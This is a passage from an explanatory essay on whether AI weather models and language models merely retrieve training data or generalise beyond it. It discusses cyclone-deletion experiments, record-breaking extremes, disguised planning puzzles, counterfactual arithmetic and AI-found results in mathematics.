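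Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centers. Sun and colleagues deleted every training state with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five hurricane classes, and a quarter of the training data. As a control, they deleted a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong cyclones. Two more training sets lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin. They trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 was below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

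| Training data | States deleted | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Randomly reduced | A quarter, none with a strong cyclone | About the same |
| No strong cyclones | All with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | About half as many | Below 970 hPa for many western Pacific storms |
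| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | About a tenth as many | Below 970 hPa for many Atlantic storms |

Hurricane Lee is a typical example. In September 2023 its winds strengthened by 140 kilometers per hour within a day. Almost all forecasts from networks trained on the complete or randomly reduced data reached Category 5, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days.

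The results were worse when the forecast began after a storm's pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa. The networks trained without strong cyclones then forecast that the storm would weaken, back toward the pressures in their training data. The barometer library failed in a similar way when the pressure was lower than any it contained. The networks trained without strong cyclones still did about as well as the others on storm tracks, weaker cyclones and ordinary global weather, so the usual scores did not reveal the failure.

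Blending is one of several methods that would produce this failure. The forecasts fell slightly below 988 hPa, which a strict average of recorded tropical pressures could not do, although an average of recorded *changes* could. A network might instead have learned a rule that is accurate for weak storms and wrong for strong ones. Similarly, an engineer who measures a spring under light loads can fit a formula that is accurate for those loads but fails under heavy ones, without having stored any of the measurements.

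The deletion itself may have contributed to the failure. Suppose ten cyclones reach 990 hPa, then six deepen past 988 hPa and four level off or weaken. Deleting every state below 988 hPa removes the six examples of further deepening and keeps the other four. Unless the earlier states clearly show which storms will deepen, the best rule any method could learn from the remaining data is that storms stop deepening at about 988 hPa. The failure is therefore weaker evidence of retrieval than it first appears.

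Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. Above the lowest layer of a tropical cyclone, the pressure force toward the center approximately balances the effects of the curved path and the Earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, Z is the height of a pressure surface, r is the distance from the center, V is the wind speed around the center, and f depends on latitude. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance, but the forecast storms did not within about 200 kilometers of the center, even when the network had trained on all the data. FourCastNet can therefore forecast Category 5 storms fairly well without accurately reproducing this balance, provided it has trained on other strong storms.

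### Learning from other oceans

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help FourCastNet forecast strong tropical cyclones. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water vapor. The relationship between pressure and wind also differs between the two. FourCastNet evidently uses more than low pressure to recognize similar cases.

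Networks that had trained on strong tropical cyclones elsewhere, but none in the western Pacific, forecast strong western Pacific storms much better than networks that had trained on no strong cyclones at all. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the first group did about as well as networks trained on the complete data. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because a network could have inferred the location from its input, for instance from the shapes of coasts and mountains, and learned separate patterns for each ocean. In an essay on the result, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that FourCastNet learned structures that storms in different regions share.

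This result rules out strictly local retrieval, such as Van den Dool's local matching. Recombination could still explain it, because a weather model that took patches from anywhere, as Kamb and Ganguli's formula does for images, could assemble an Atlantic hurricane from pieces of Pacific typhoons. A transition rule could also explain it, since a general rule for tropical cyclones would carry over from one ocean to another.

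### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a square 100 kilometers wide around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, nearly twice the 33 mm maximum in the training period. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how three AI weather models forecast the storm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS, the European center's AI model, forecast a peak above 50 mm. GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the time and place about right but forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead. The European center's physics-based model also forecast the event accurately.

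A model that averaged Dubai's own past outcomes could not have forecast more than 33 mm. Sun and colleagues consider two ways the AI models might have exceeded that limit. In *extrapolation*, the model learns from weaker events near Dubai and extends the pattern to a stronger one. In *translocation*, it learns from similar events of equal or greater strength in other regions.

The training data had plenty of relevant examples from other regions. The storm was an *extratropical cyclone*, the ordinary low-pressure system of the middle latitudes. Many such storms between 20° and 50° north had brought as much rain in the training period, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The southerly wind and the humidity near Dubai each had precedents, but together they carried more moisture northward than in any earlier storm there. This combination had occurred in other regions.

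To test translocation, Sun and colleagues trained the finished GraphCast further on altered data. They limited the rainfall in similar storms outside the Dubai area to 30 mm in 12 hours and left the data for Dubai unchanged. If GraphCast had extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker storms, its rainfall forecast should have stayed about the same. Instead, the forecast peak dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressures correctly. Its accuracy for other weather hardly changed.

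This is good evidence that the Dubai forecast depended on storms elsewhere, but it doesn't show how GraphCast used them. The experiment replaced correct rainfall with false values instead of removing the storms. If GraphCast had learned one general rule for how much rain a moist southerly wind brings, training on false values for Europe and America would have changed the rule for Dubai too. If it had stored pieces of storms and reused them, the rainfall stored with those pieces would have been false. Either would explain the drop to 30 mm.

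Sun and colleagues also measured which parts of the input map affected the rainfall forecast for Dubai six hours later, and found that in GraphCast these parts were spread over the globe. They suggest that this wide view might help a model learn from distant storms, but acknowledge that it doesn't prove translocation. A wide view isn't necessary either, because a convolutional network can transfer what it learns while looking only at small patches. GraphCast has evidently also learned some connections that aren't physical, since even a sound wave travels only about 6,500 kilometers in six hours, and parts of the map farther away than that affected its forecast.

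### Heavy rain that was not new

A forecast that is too weak doesn't necessarily mean the event was missing from the training data. In the Dubai study, Sun and colleagues tested GraphCast on the five heaviest rainfalls from extratropical cyclones in 2020–2023, each peaking at roughly 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast had trained on even heavier rainfalls of this kind, but its forecasts five days ahead peaked at only 30 to 60 mm.

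One reason is *spectral bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn large smooth features more readily than small sharp ones. Another is that squared error penalizes a misplaced storm more than a missed one. Suppose 60 mm of rain falls at one grid point and a model forecasts 60 mm at the next point instead. The error is 60 mm at each point, for a total squared error of 7,200. A forecast of no rain anywhere has an error at only one point, for a total of 3,600. Forecasting 30 mm at both points lowers the total to 1,800. When the exact location is uncertain, training to reduce squared error thus favors weak, spread-out rain.

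FuXi's developers trained it to keep squared error low over long forecasts, and the rain it forecast for Dubai five days ahead was far too weak. One day ahead, when the location was more certain, it forecast 44 mm. The training data were the same for both forecasts, so missing examples can't explain the difference.

### A deletion test for recombination

To demonstrate translocation directly, researchers would have to delete the strong storms elsewhere from the training data and retrain GraphCast from scratch. Sun and colleagues did not do this because of the cost. Even that experiment would not distinguish recombination from a general rule, since both might fail without examples of heavy rain. It could also create the same false limit as the cyclone experiment, because researchers would choose which storms to delete by their outcome.

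A better test would select them by their causes. Researchers could delete every case, anywhere in the world, in which a strong wind and very humid air occurred together, whether or not much rain followed. They would keep strong dry winds and weak humid ones. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that rainfall equals wind times humidity. The remaining data might then include these cases:

- strong dry wind: 20 × 4 = 80
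- weak humid wind: 5 × 16 = 80

For a strong humid wind, the rule gives 20 × 16 = 320, whereas any average of the two recorded outcomes gives 80. Recombination can place a windy patch beside a humid one, but no stored patch shows what happens when both conditions occur in the same place. If the network still forecast very heavy rain, it would have learned how wind and humidity act together, which is part of a transition rule.

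Failure would be harder to interpret, so the researchers should enlarge the deleted set in steps. If the network recombines past patches, its errors should grow as the closest remaining patch becomes less similar, but if it has learned a rule, they should stay small until the remaining data no longer determine that rule. An analog method that joins local matches from the same data would show how accurate recombination can be. The network should also forecast a range of outcomes instead of their average, so that the effects of training on squared error are not mistaken for retrieval.

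*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a deletion test. StormGen, a model that generates sequences of rainfall maps, was trained on data that excluded the 96 storms with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. It then generated 32 possible versions of each missing storm from the storm's initial rainfall. Many were longer and more intense than the limit for the training data.

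But this limit applied to *combinations* of duration and intensity. A model could exceed it by recombining hours of heavy rain like those in its training data into a longer storm. Generating a plausible extreme storm is also easier than forecasting when and where a particular one will occur.

### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Single storms like Dubai's may not be typical, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for records worldwide. For each land grid point and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, excluding Antarctica, heat records were broken 162,751 times, cold records 32,991 times and wind records 53,345 times. One heat wave can break records at many neighboring points, so the number of separate events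 is much smaller.

In a comparison of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the European center's physics-based model, the AI models mostly had smaller errors over all days. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model had smaller errors at almost every forecast length, and its advantage was largest in short forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models forecast too few records, and the ones they did forecast tended to be too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, mainly because the forecasts fell further short. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a "soft" cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They conclude that AI models "essentially interpolate between observed historical weather patterns", which is close to the blending account.

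However, the training data may still contain similar temperatures from other places or seasons. A temperature that breaks the March record at one place may be ordinary there in May, or in March a few hundred kilometers to the south. A model that could transfer patterns freely between places and seasons would often have suitable examples. If the cap is real, it suggests that AI models transfer what they learn about temperature less freely than GraphCast did with rain in Dubai.

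A cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022 fits the blending account better. Temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. According to Messori and colleagues, AI models predicted the front's timing three to four days ahead better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models smoothed out the extreme temperature contrast. The researchers who studied the case suspect that the AI models had learned the typical speed of such fronts, which was faster than the physics-based models predicted for this one. The linear formulas that Lorenz examined in the 1950s also relied on normal speeds. Relying on a typical speed can thus improve a forecast's timing even when the forecast misses what was unusual about the event.

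### Why a perfect average falls short

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that AI models have a built-in limit. The three models that Zhang and colleagues tested are *deterministic*, meaning they give one forecast instead of a range. Training to reduce squared error makes such a model forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that even a perfect forecast of the average will be too low, on average, for events selected because they turned out extreme.

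For example, suppose the record is 39°C and, given everything known today, tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C. A perfect forecast of the average would be 40°C.

| Days selected | Average outcome | Error of the 40°C forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40°C | 0°C |
| Above 39°C | 42°C | −2°C |
| Above 41°C | 43°C | −3°C |
| Above 43°C | 44°C | −4°C |

The forecast falls further short as the margin grows, even though the forecaster knows the exact probabilities and has no cap. Growing underprediction alone therefore does not show that a model cannot go beyond its training data.

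But this argument explains only part of the result. A forecaster who picked one of the five temperatures at random each time would also be right on average over all days and 2°C too low on the days above 39°C. Selection therefore also affects a physics-based model that forecasts a single possible outcome, yet in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the physics-based model fell short by much less.

Part of the difference comes from how they measured error. Following common practice, they compared the AI models with ERA5 and the physics-based model with the European center's operational analysis, its own estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. The two estimates sometimes disagree, even about which days broke a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and judged all the models by the same estimate. The typical errors two days ahead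 on ERA5's heat and wind records were as follows:

| Records and estimate used to measure error | Physics-based model | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, measured against ERA5 | 2.27°C | 1.42°C |
| Heat, measured against the operational analysis | 0.87°C | 1.40°C |
| Wind, measured against ERA5 | 1.35 m/s | 1.59 m/s |
| Wind, measured against the operational analysis | 1.16 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For both heat and cold, the ranking reversed depending on the estimate, so those results are poor evidence of a cap. The physics-based model kept its advantage for wind with every estimate.

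Averaging may explain some of the wind errors. These AI models predict the wind's eastward and northward components. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 20 m/s toward the east or 20 m/s toward the north, the average is 10 m/s east and 10 m/s north, which combine to a wind of only about 14 m/s. A model that predicts the average can therefore forecast winds that are too weak even when every possible outcome is a strong wind.

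### Probabilistic forecasts beyond the record

Newer AI weather models are *probabilistic*, meaning they produce an *ensemble* of different forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast) with the European center's physics-based ensemble. They used weather records broken on land in 2022, relative to 1979–2021. Their main score covers only the part of the forecast beyond the record and penalizes both missed records and false alarms.

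In forecasts two days ahead, all four AI models did better than the physics-based ensemble on temperature when judged against ERA5. Their scores were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. At ten days, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind at two days, three of the models scored 16–19% better than the ensemble, but the small GenCast scored 29% worse.

They then looked further beyond the record, measuring the distance in standard deviations of the normal year-to-year variation in a month's extremes. At two standard deviations beyond the heat record, the AI models' advantage two days ahead rose to 55–62%. This is not strong evidence of extrapolation, because there were only 28 such cases, counting each grid point and time separately. Most of the advantage also came from fewer false alarms, since the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight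 times as often as it occurred. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error over the whole range of outcomes was 18% larger than that of the physics-based ensemble.

The cold records are better evidence. There were 203 cases at least two standard deviations beyond the record, and all four AI models did better than the physics-based ensemble on the cases that actually occurred. WeatherNext 2 had about half the ensemble's error on those cases. Any blend of a place's own past temperatures for that month would have given these outcomes a probability of zero.

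Other recent tests also favor probabilistic models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, and *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three such models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models in operational use improved on the physics-based ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. The training data include strong cyclones, so the cyclone result shows skill with rare events rather than with events missing from training.

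The newer results make a general cap on AI forecasts unlikely, but they don't rule out recombination. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble conditions elsewhere in a global model's training data, as in Dubai. They also didn't train deterministic and probabilistic versions of the same model, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from forecasting a range of outcomes. Repeating the cyclone deletion test with a probabilistic model would be more informative than testing more records of this kind.

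### An ocean under a different orbit

A model may also have to simulate a climate that differs from its training data for centuries at a time. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) treats this as a separate challenge from rare weather, because the model has to respond correctly to changes in conditions such as sunlight. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained neural networks on nearly 300 years of a simulated ocean under pre-industrial conditions. They then tested the networks on simulating the ocean of 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the seasons.

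Each network received the ocean's current temperature and salinity, along with the wind stress, heat flow and sunlight at the surface, and predicted the ocean's state a month later. A physics-based climate model had simulated both periods, so Subel and Zanna could check the predictions against the simulation, as Lorenz had done with his artificial weather.

The networks reproduced the main pattern of temperature change in the upper ocean and the changes in the seasonal cycle and in where the ocean varied most, but they underestimated the size of all these changes. Two simpler methods estimated the ocean's state directly from surface conditions, without stepping it forward in time. They recovered much of the large-scale pattern near the surface but missed the changes in the seasonal cycle and in variability. The networks must therefore have learned something about how the ocean changes over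 time, and not only which ocean states usually accompany which surface conditions.

The networks did less well below the surface, where they failed to reproduce the slow changes caused by the ocean's own circulation. Subel and Zanna also changed the surface conditions one at a time and found that the separate responses added up almost exactly to the networks' full response. Adding responses works when the causes act independently, but it would miss an effect that depends on two causes together, like the rain from a strong, humid wind.

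Subel and Zanna chose this period because the ocean's temperatures and salinities stayed within familiar limits, which also made the test easier. In any region, at most 0.01% of the values fell outside the range of the training data, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation of global warming. The networks had to handle familiar values in new places and seasons, which a model might do by applying a general rule or by recombining local patterns. The effects of longer training did not show which method the networks used, since those that became more accurate in the pre-industrial climate did not always respond better to the ancient one.

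## How language models do on altered and new problems

Researchers tested FourCastNet on unfamiliar storms by deleting strong cyclones from its training data. The same experiment is difficult with a language model. A search for low pressure finds every strong cyclone, but no simple search finds every text that could help with a type of problem, and retraining a large language model is very expensive. Researchers therefore usually change the test instead of the training data. They take a familiar problem and change its names, numbers or conventions but keep its structure. A model that has learned how to solve such problems should do about as well on the new version, while one that relies on resemblance to solved examples should do worse. Researchers can also pose problems that nobody has solved, so that no text contains the answer.

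### A planning problem in disguise

*PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests from Kambhampati's group, includes a puzzle called Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to build stacks. In an example from *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), an orange block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have the blue block on the orange one. A disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but replaces the words:

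| | Plain wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Orange is on top of blue | Object a craves object b |
| | Nothing is on top of orange | Province object a |
| | Blue is on the table | Planet object b |
| | The hand is empty | Harmony |
| Goal | Blue is on top of orange | Object b craves object a |
| Step 1 | Unstack orange from blue | Feast object a from object b |
| Step 2 | Put down orange | Succumb object a |
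| Step 3 | Pick up blue | Attack object b |
| Step 4 | Stack blue on orange | Overcome object b from object a |

The disguised prompt also gives the rules for each action. For example, one may "feast" a from b only if a "craves" b and both "province a" and "harmony" are true. A solver can find the plan by tracking these conditions, without needing to know that "craves" means "lies on top of", so the two versions are the same problem for ordinary planning software.

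Early language models solved almost none of the disguised problems. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3, InstructGPT and BLOOM on finding the shortest plan. The best result was 8 correct out of 600 with misleading words, and 4 out of 600 with random strings. These models also solved few plain problems, so the disguise could not lower their scores much. GPT-4 gives a clearer test because it solved about a third of the plain problems but hardly any disguised ones.

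*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested whether models did better when given a dictionary from the disguised words to the plain ones. The dictionary should remove most of the difficulty for a model that can translate words and solve plain Blocksworld. It barely helped, which suggests that these models could not reliably combine two things they could do separately.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Mystery Blocksworld had been public for two years, so o1-preview's training data might have included its vocabulary. When they made a new disguise from random strings, the score fell to 37.3%, though earlier models had scored zero on this version. The 60-point drop from the plain problems suggests that o1-preview was not simply applying the rules, but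 it still solved more than a third of the newly disguised problems, which is hard to explain by recall of solved problems alone.

### Newer planning results

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder problems. Their Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks and could need more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench. They generated 360 new problems, 45 for each of eight puzzles, and used a program to check every plan. For the disguised version, they replaced all the names with random strings.

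| System | Plain problems solved | Disguised problems solved | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning software) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-4.1's results fit the retrieval account. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's model from early 2026, solved only 14 fewer problems and still nearly matched Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

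In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified the original puzzle from the structure alone, so recognition might explain its scores on the disguised versions. It named the original consistently for four of the eight puzzles, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and never for the other four. But its score fell by seven problems in each group, from 104 to 97 where it named the puzzle and from 141 to 134 where it did not. If recognition had been essential, the score should have fallen much more in the second group. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model may use a resemblance that it never mentions.

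Recognizing a puzzle is also different from remembering its solution. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. Gemini could have learned this well-known strategy from a textbook, but the strategy works for any arrangement of blocks, so a model that has memorized it and can carry it out has learned a rule.

The length of the plans makes simple matching less plausible. A single illegal step makes a plan invalid, so a model that got each step right 99% of the time would complete only 13% of 200-step plans. The best models produced valid plans longer than that. Copying fragments of old plans would not produce such plans unless something also ensured that each fragment was legal where the model used it.

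### Disguise makes problems harder for people too

People's reasoning also depends on wording, so a drop in performance on disguised problems doesn't by itself show that a language model is retrieving answers. In a classic psychology puzzle, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule about the cards. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox found that none of their students solved an abstract version, but nearly three quarters solved one with the same structure about who may drink beer.

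A defender of the retrieval account could reply that people often retrieve too. If so, the account claims only a difference of degree between people and models. It would be fairer to compare how much of the loss each can recover with more effort. A person given random names would slow down and make notes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro likewise wrote much longer reasoning for disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

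### Arithmetic in an unusual base

*Counterfactual tasks* change a convention that a familiar task takes for granted. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models to add numbers in bases other than ten. In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, each column holds digits up to 8, so the sum works out like this:

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
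2. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The answer is 100.

GPT-4 was nearly perfect at addition in base ten and much less accurate in other bases. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Addition in base 9 is hardly more complicated than in base 8, so the difference probably reflects how often each base appears in the training text. One would expect this of a model that relies on similar examples. But practice can also help people apply a rule more reliably, so the models could instead have learned a rule imperfectly.

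In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "abc changes to abd, so what does ijk change to?", along with versions that used a shuffled alphabet. People remained accurate on the shuffled versions, while the models' scores dropped sharply. This is stronger evidence than a drop in the models alone, because the new versions were evidently not much harder for people. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models' trouble was with counting positions in the new alphabet, not with seeing the analogy. When Webb's team let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. The original drop therefore showed a real weakness, though perhaps not in finding the rule.

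### New numbers in school mathematics

GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple introduced in 2024, changes the names and numbers in school word problems. They turned 100 problems from a popular test into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Most models did worse on the new versions. Small models lost up to about nine percentage points, but GPT-4o lost less than one.

Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that many of these drops could be noise. With 100 questions, a model whose true success rate is 90% will often score anywhere from 84% to 96%, so a three-point drop means little. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder whether or not a model has seen the original problem. Most models scored lower on the new versions, which is some evidence of memorization, but less than it seems, since they all answered the same questions.

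Mirzadeh and colleagues also found much larger effects when they added a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked in total if he picked 44, 58 and 88 over three days. The answer is 190. When the problem also mentioned that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average, models often subtracted five and answered 185. Noise can't explain the drops on such problems, which were as large as 65 points for some models and about 17 for o1-preview.

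Replay does not explain these mistakes very well, since no stored answer to this problem would be 185. They look more like the mistakes of a pupil who subtracts whenever a problem contains the word "left". The models had learned that numbers in word problems usually matter, and relying on that works for most textbook problems.

### Reliability on easy questions

Recent models rarely fail such simple problems, so testers now look at how consistently they succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Each of its 136 question families has a newly written original and three variants with different names, order or layout but the same logic.

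Kelly and colleagues put every question to each of 18 models six times. From the results they estimated how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the 16-answer measure. The scores of three leading models show how the gap arises:

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 |
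|---|---|---|---|
| One question, one try | 97.8% | 95.6% | 93.4% |
| One question, right four times out of four | 97.5% | 93.8% | 91.5% |
| All four versions, right four times each | 92.4% | 80.5% | 73.7% |

Some decline is inevitable. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The real figures are higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's first two scores are almost equal, so nearly all its errors come from questions it gets wrong every time.

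The gap doesn't point to retrieval, because the original questions were also new and about as hard as the variants. In families where a model failed, the original was the most-failed question about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance. The test therefore measures how consistently models answer similar new questions, not how much worse they do when a familiar question changes, which would suggest retrieval.

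Most of the wrong answers (73%) came from a simpler problem with visual perception, mainly mistakes about positions, directions and the number of objects. Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element, and partly hidden objects often caused mistakes. More reasoning helped little with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high effort, its 16-answer score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. A model that misreads a picture will give a wrong answer even if its reasoning is sound, just as a good physics-based weather model will give a poor forecast if the observations it starts from are wrong.

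More direct signs of retrieval were rare. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. These errors make up less than 1% of all answers from the 18 models. Both figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the errors by cause, but a second AI model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

The best models were also very reliable on the questions closest to the disguised planning problems. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 16-answer score of 98.3% on the mathematical and symbolic group, which includes manipulating symbols by rule while ignoring their meaning. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so ordinary easy questions would probably give even higher scores.

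Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original problems correctly without calculators or other tools. They did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects, where models did badly, was among the volunteers' easiest tasks. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right.

### Open problems with published answers

An unsolved problem should be a better test, since there is no answer to retrieve, but it is easy to mistake a solved problem for an unsolved one. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes them as ranging from minor curiosities to central problems in number theory.

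In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems on this list. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. This was plain retrieval, though it was useful because experts had overlooked those papers.

People make the same mistake without AI. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of the solutions were years old. An obscure problem is therefore a poor test of whether a model can go beyond its training text, and a famous one is much better because many specialists would have noticed an existing solution.

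### New mathematics in 2026

The *unit distance problem* asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while placing them at the corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample that an internal model had found. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result so far. Mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove the conjecture, so a model that repeated what the literature suggested would more likely have supported it than refuted it.

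By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had settled another old question, the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each such function has a Jacobian, a table of slopes like the one local regression estimates in analog forecasting. The conjecture was that if the table's determinant, a number calculated from its entries, is the same everywhere and not zero, then another function of the same type can undo the first. The counterexample shows that this is false for lists of three or more numbers. Checking it means calculating the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this check is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example.

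On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of these problems and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. 42% of the results also had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. One paper proved that no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis says that they all have a real part of exactly 1/2. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis, working with internal Claude models.

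These successes spanned many fields. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The comparison matters because a program can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many candidates, but it can't prove a statement about infinitely many cases that way.

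Neither replay nor blending can explain these results, since averaging two proofs does not produce a proof. The results are also evidence against reliance on a patchwork of superficial cues, which might suggest a promising approach but would not be enough to complete a long argument. Recombination is harder to rule out.

### Known techniques in new places

The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own methods in the October papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer explains that the method replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, and that he had used it in unexpected contexts himself. The method and two papers based on it appeared in the solutions of two problems that "could not be farther apart". This is an especially clear example of the recombination that the retrieval account describes. Sauer still called the solutions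 "deeply creative", and his remark that mathematicians have only a few tricks suggests that people work in much the same way.

The paper on the zeta function gives mixed evidence. It describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, but it also includes a new *sieve*, a tool for counting numbers with certain properties. Another paper showed that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the problem had stayed open because nobody could find a particular kind of definition of the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof does not use that definition. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits all 372 papers with "clever new ideas".

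Whether an idea is new depends on the size of the pieces it is divided into. A proof may use a new sieve, but the sieve rests on known lemmas, and those rest on ordinary steps of logic. At the level of logical steps, every proof is a recombination, including Euclid's. The claim that models only recombine familiar pieces is testable only if its defenders say in advance what counts as a familiar piece, such as a previously published theorem or technique. By that standard, some of the new results go beyond recombination, though many rely heavily on it.

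The pieces of a proof also have to fit together. An image with extra fingers, like those from Kamb and Ganguli's formula, is still recognizable, but a proof with one invalid step fails. Either the model must make sure that every known result applies where the proof uses it, or a separate checker must reject the attempts that fail.

### Search with a checker

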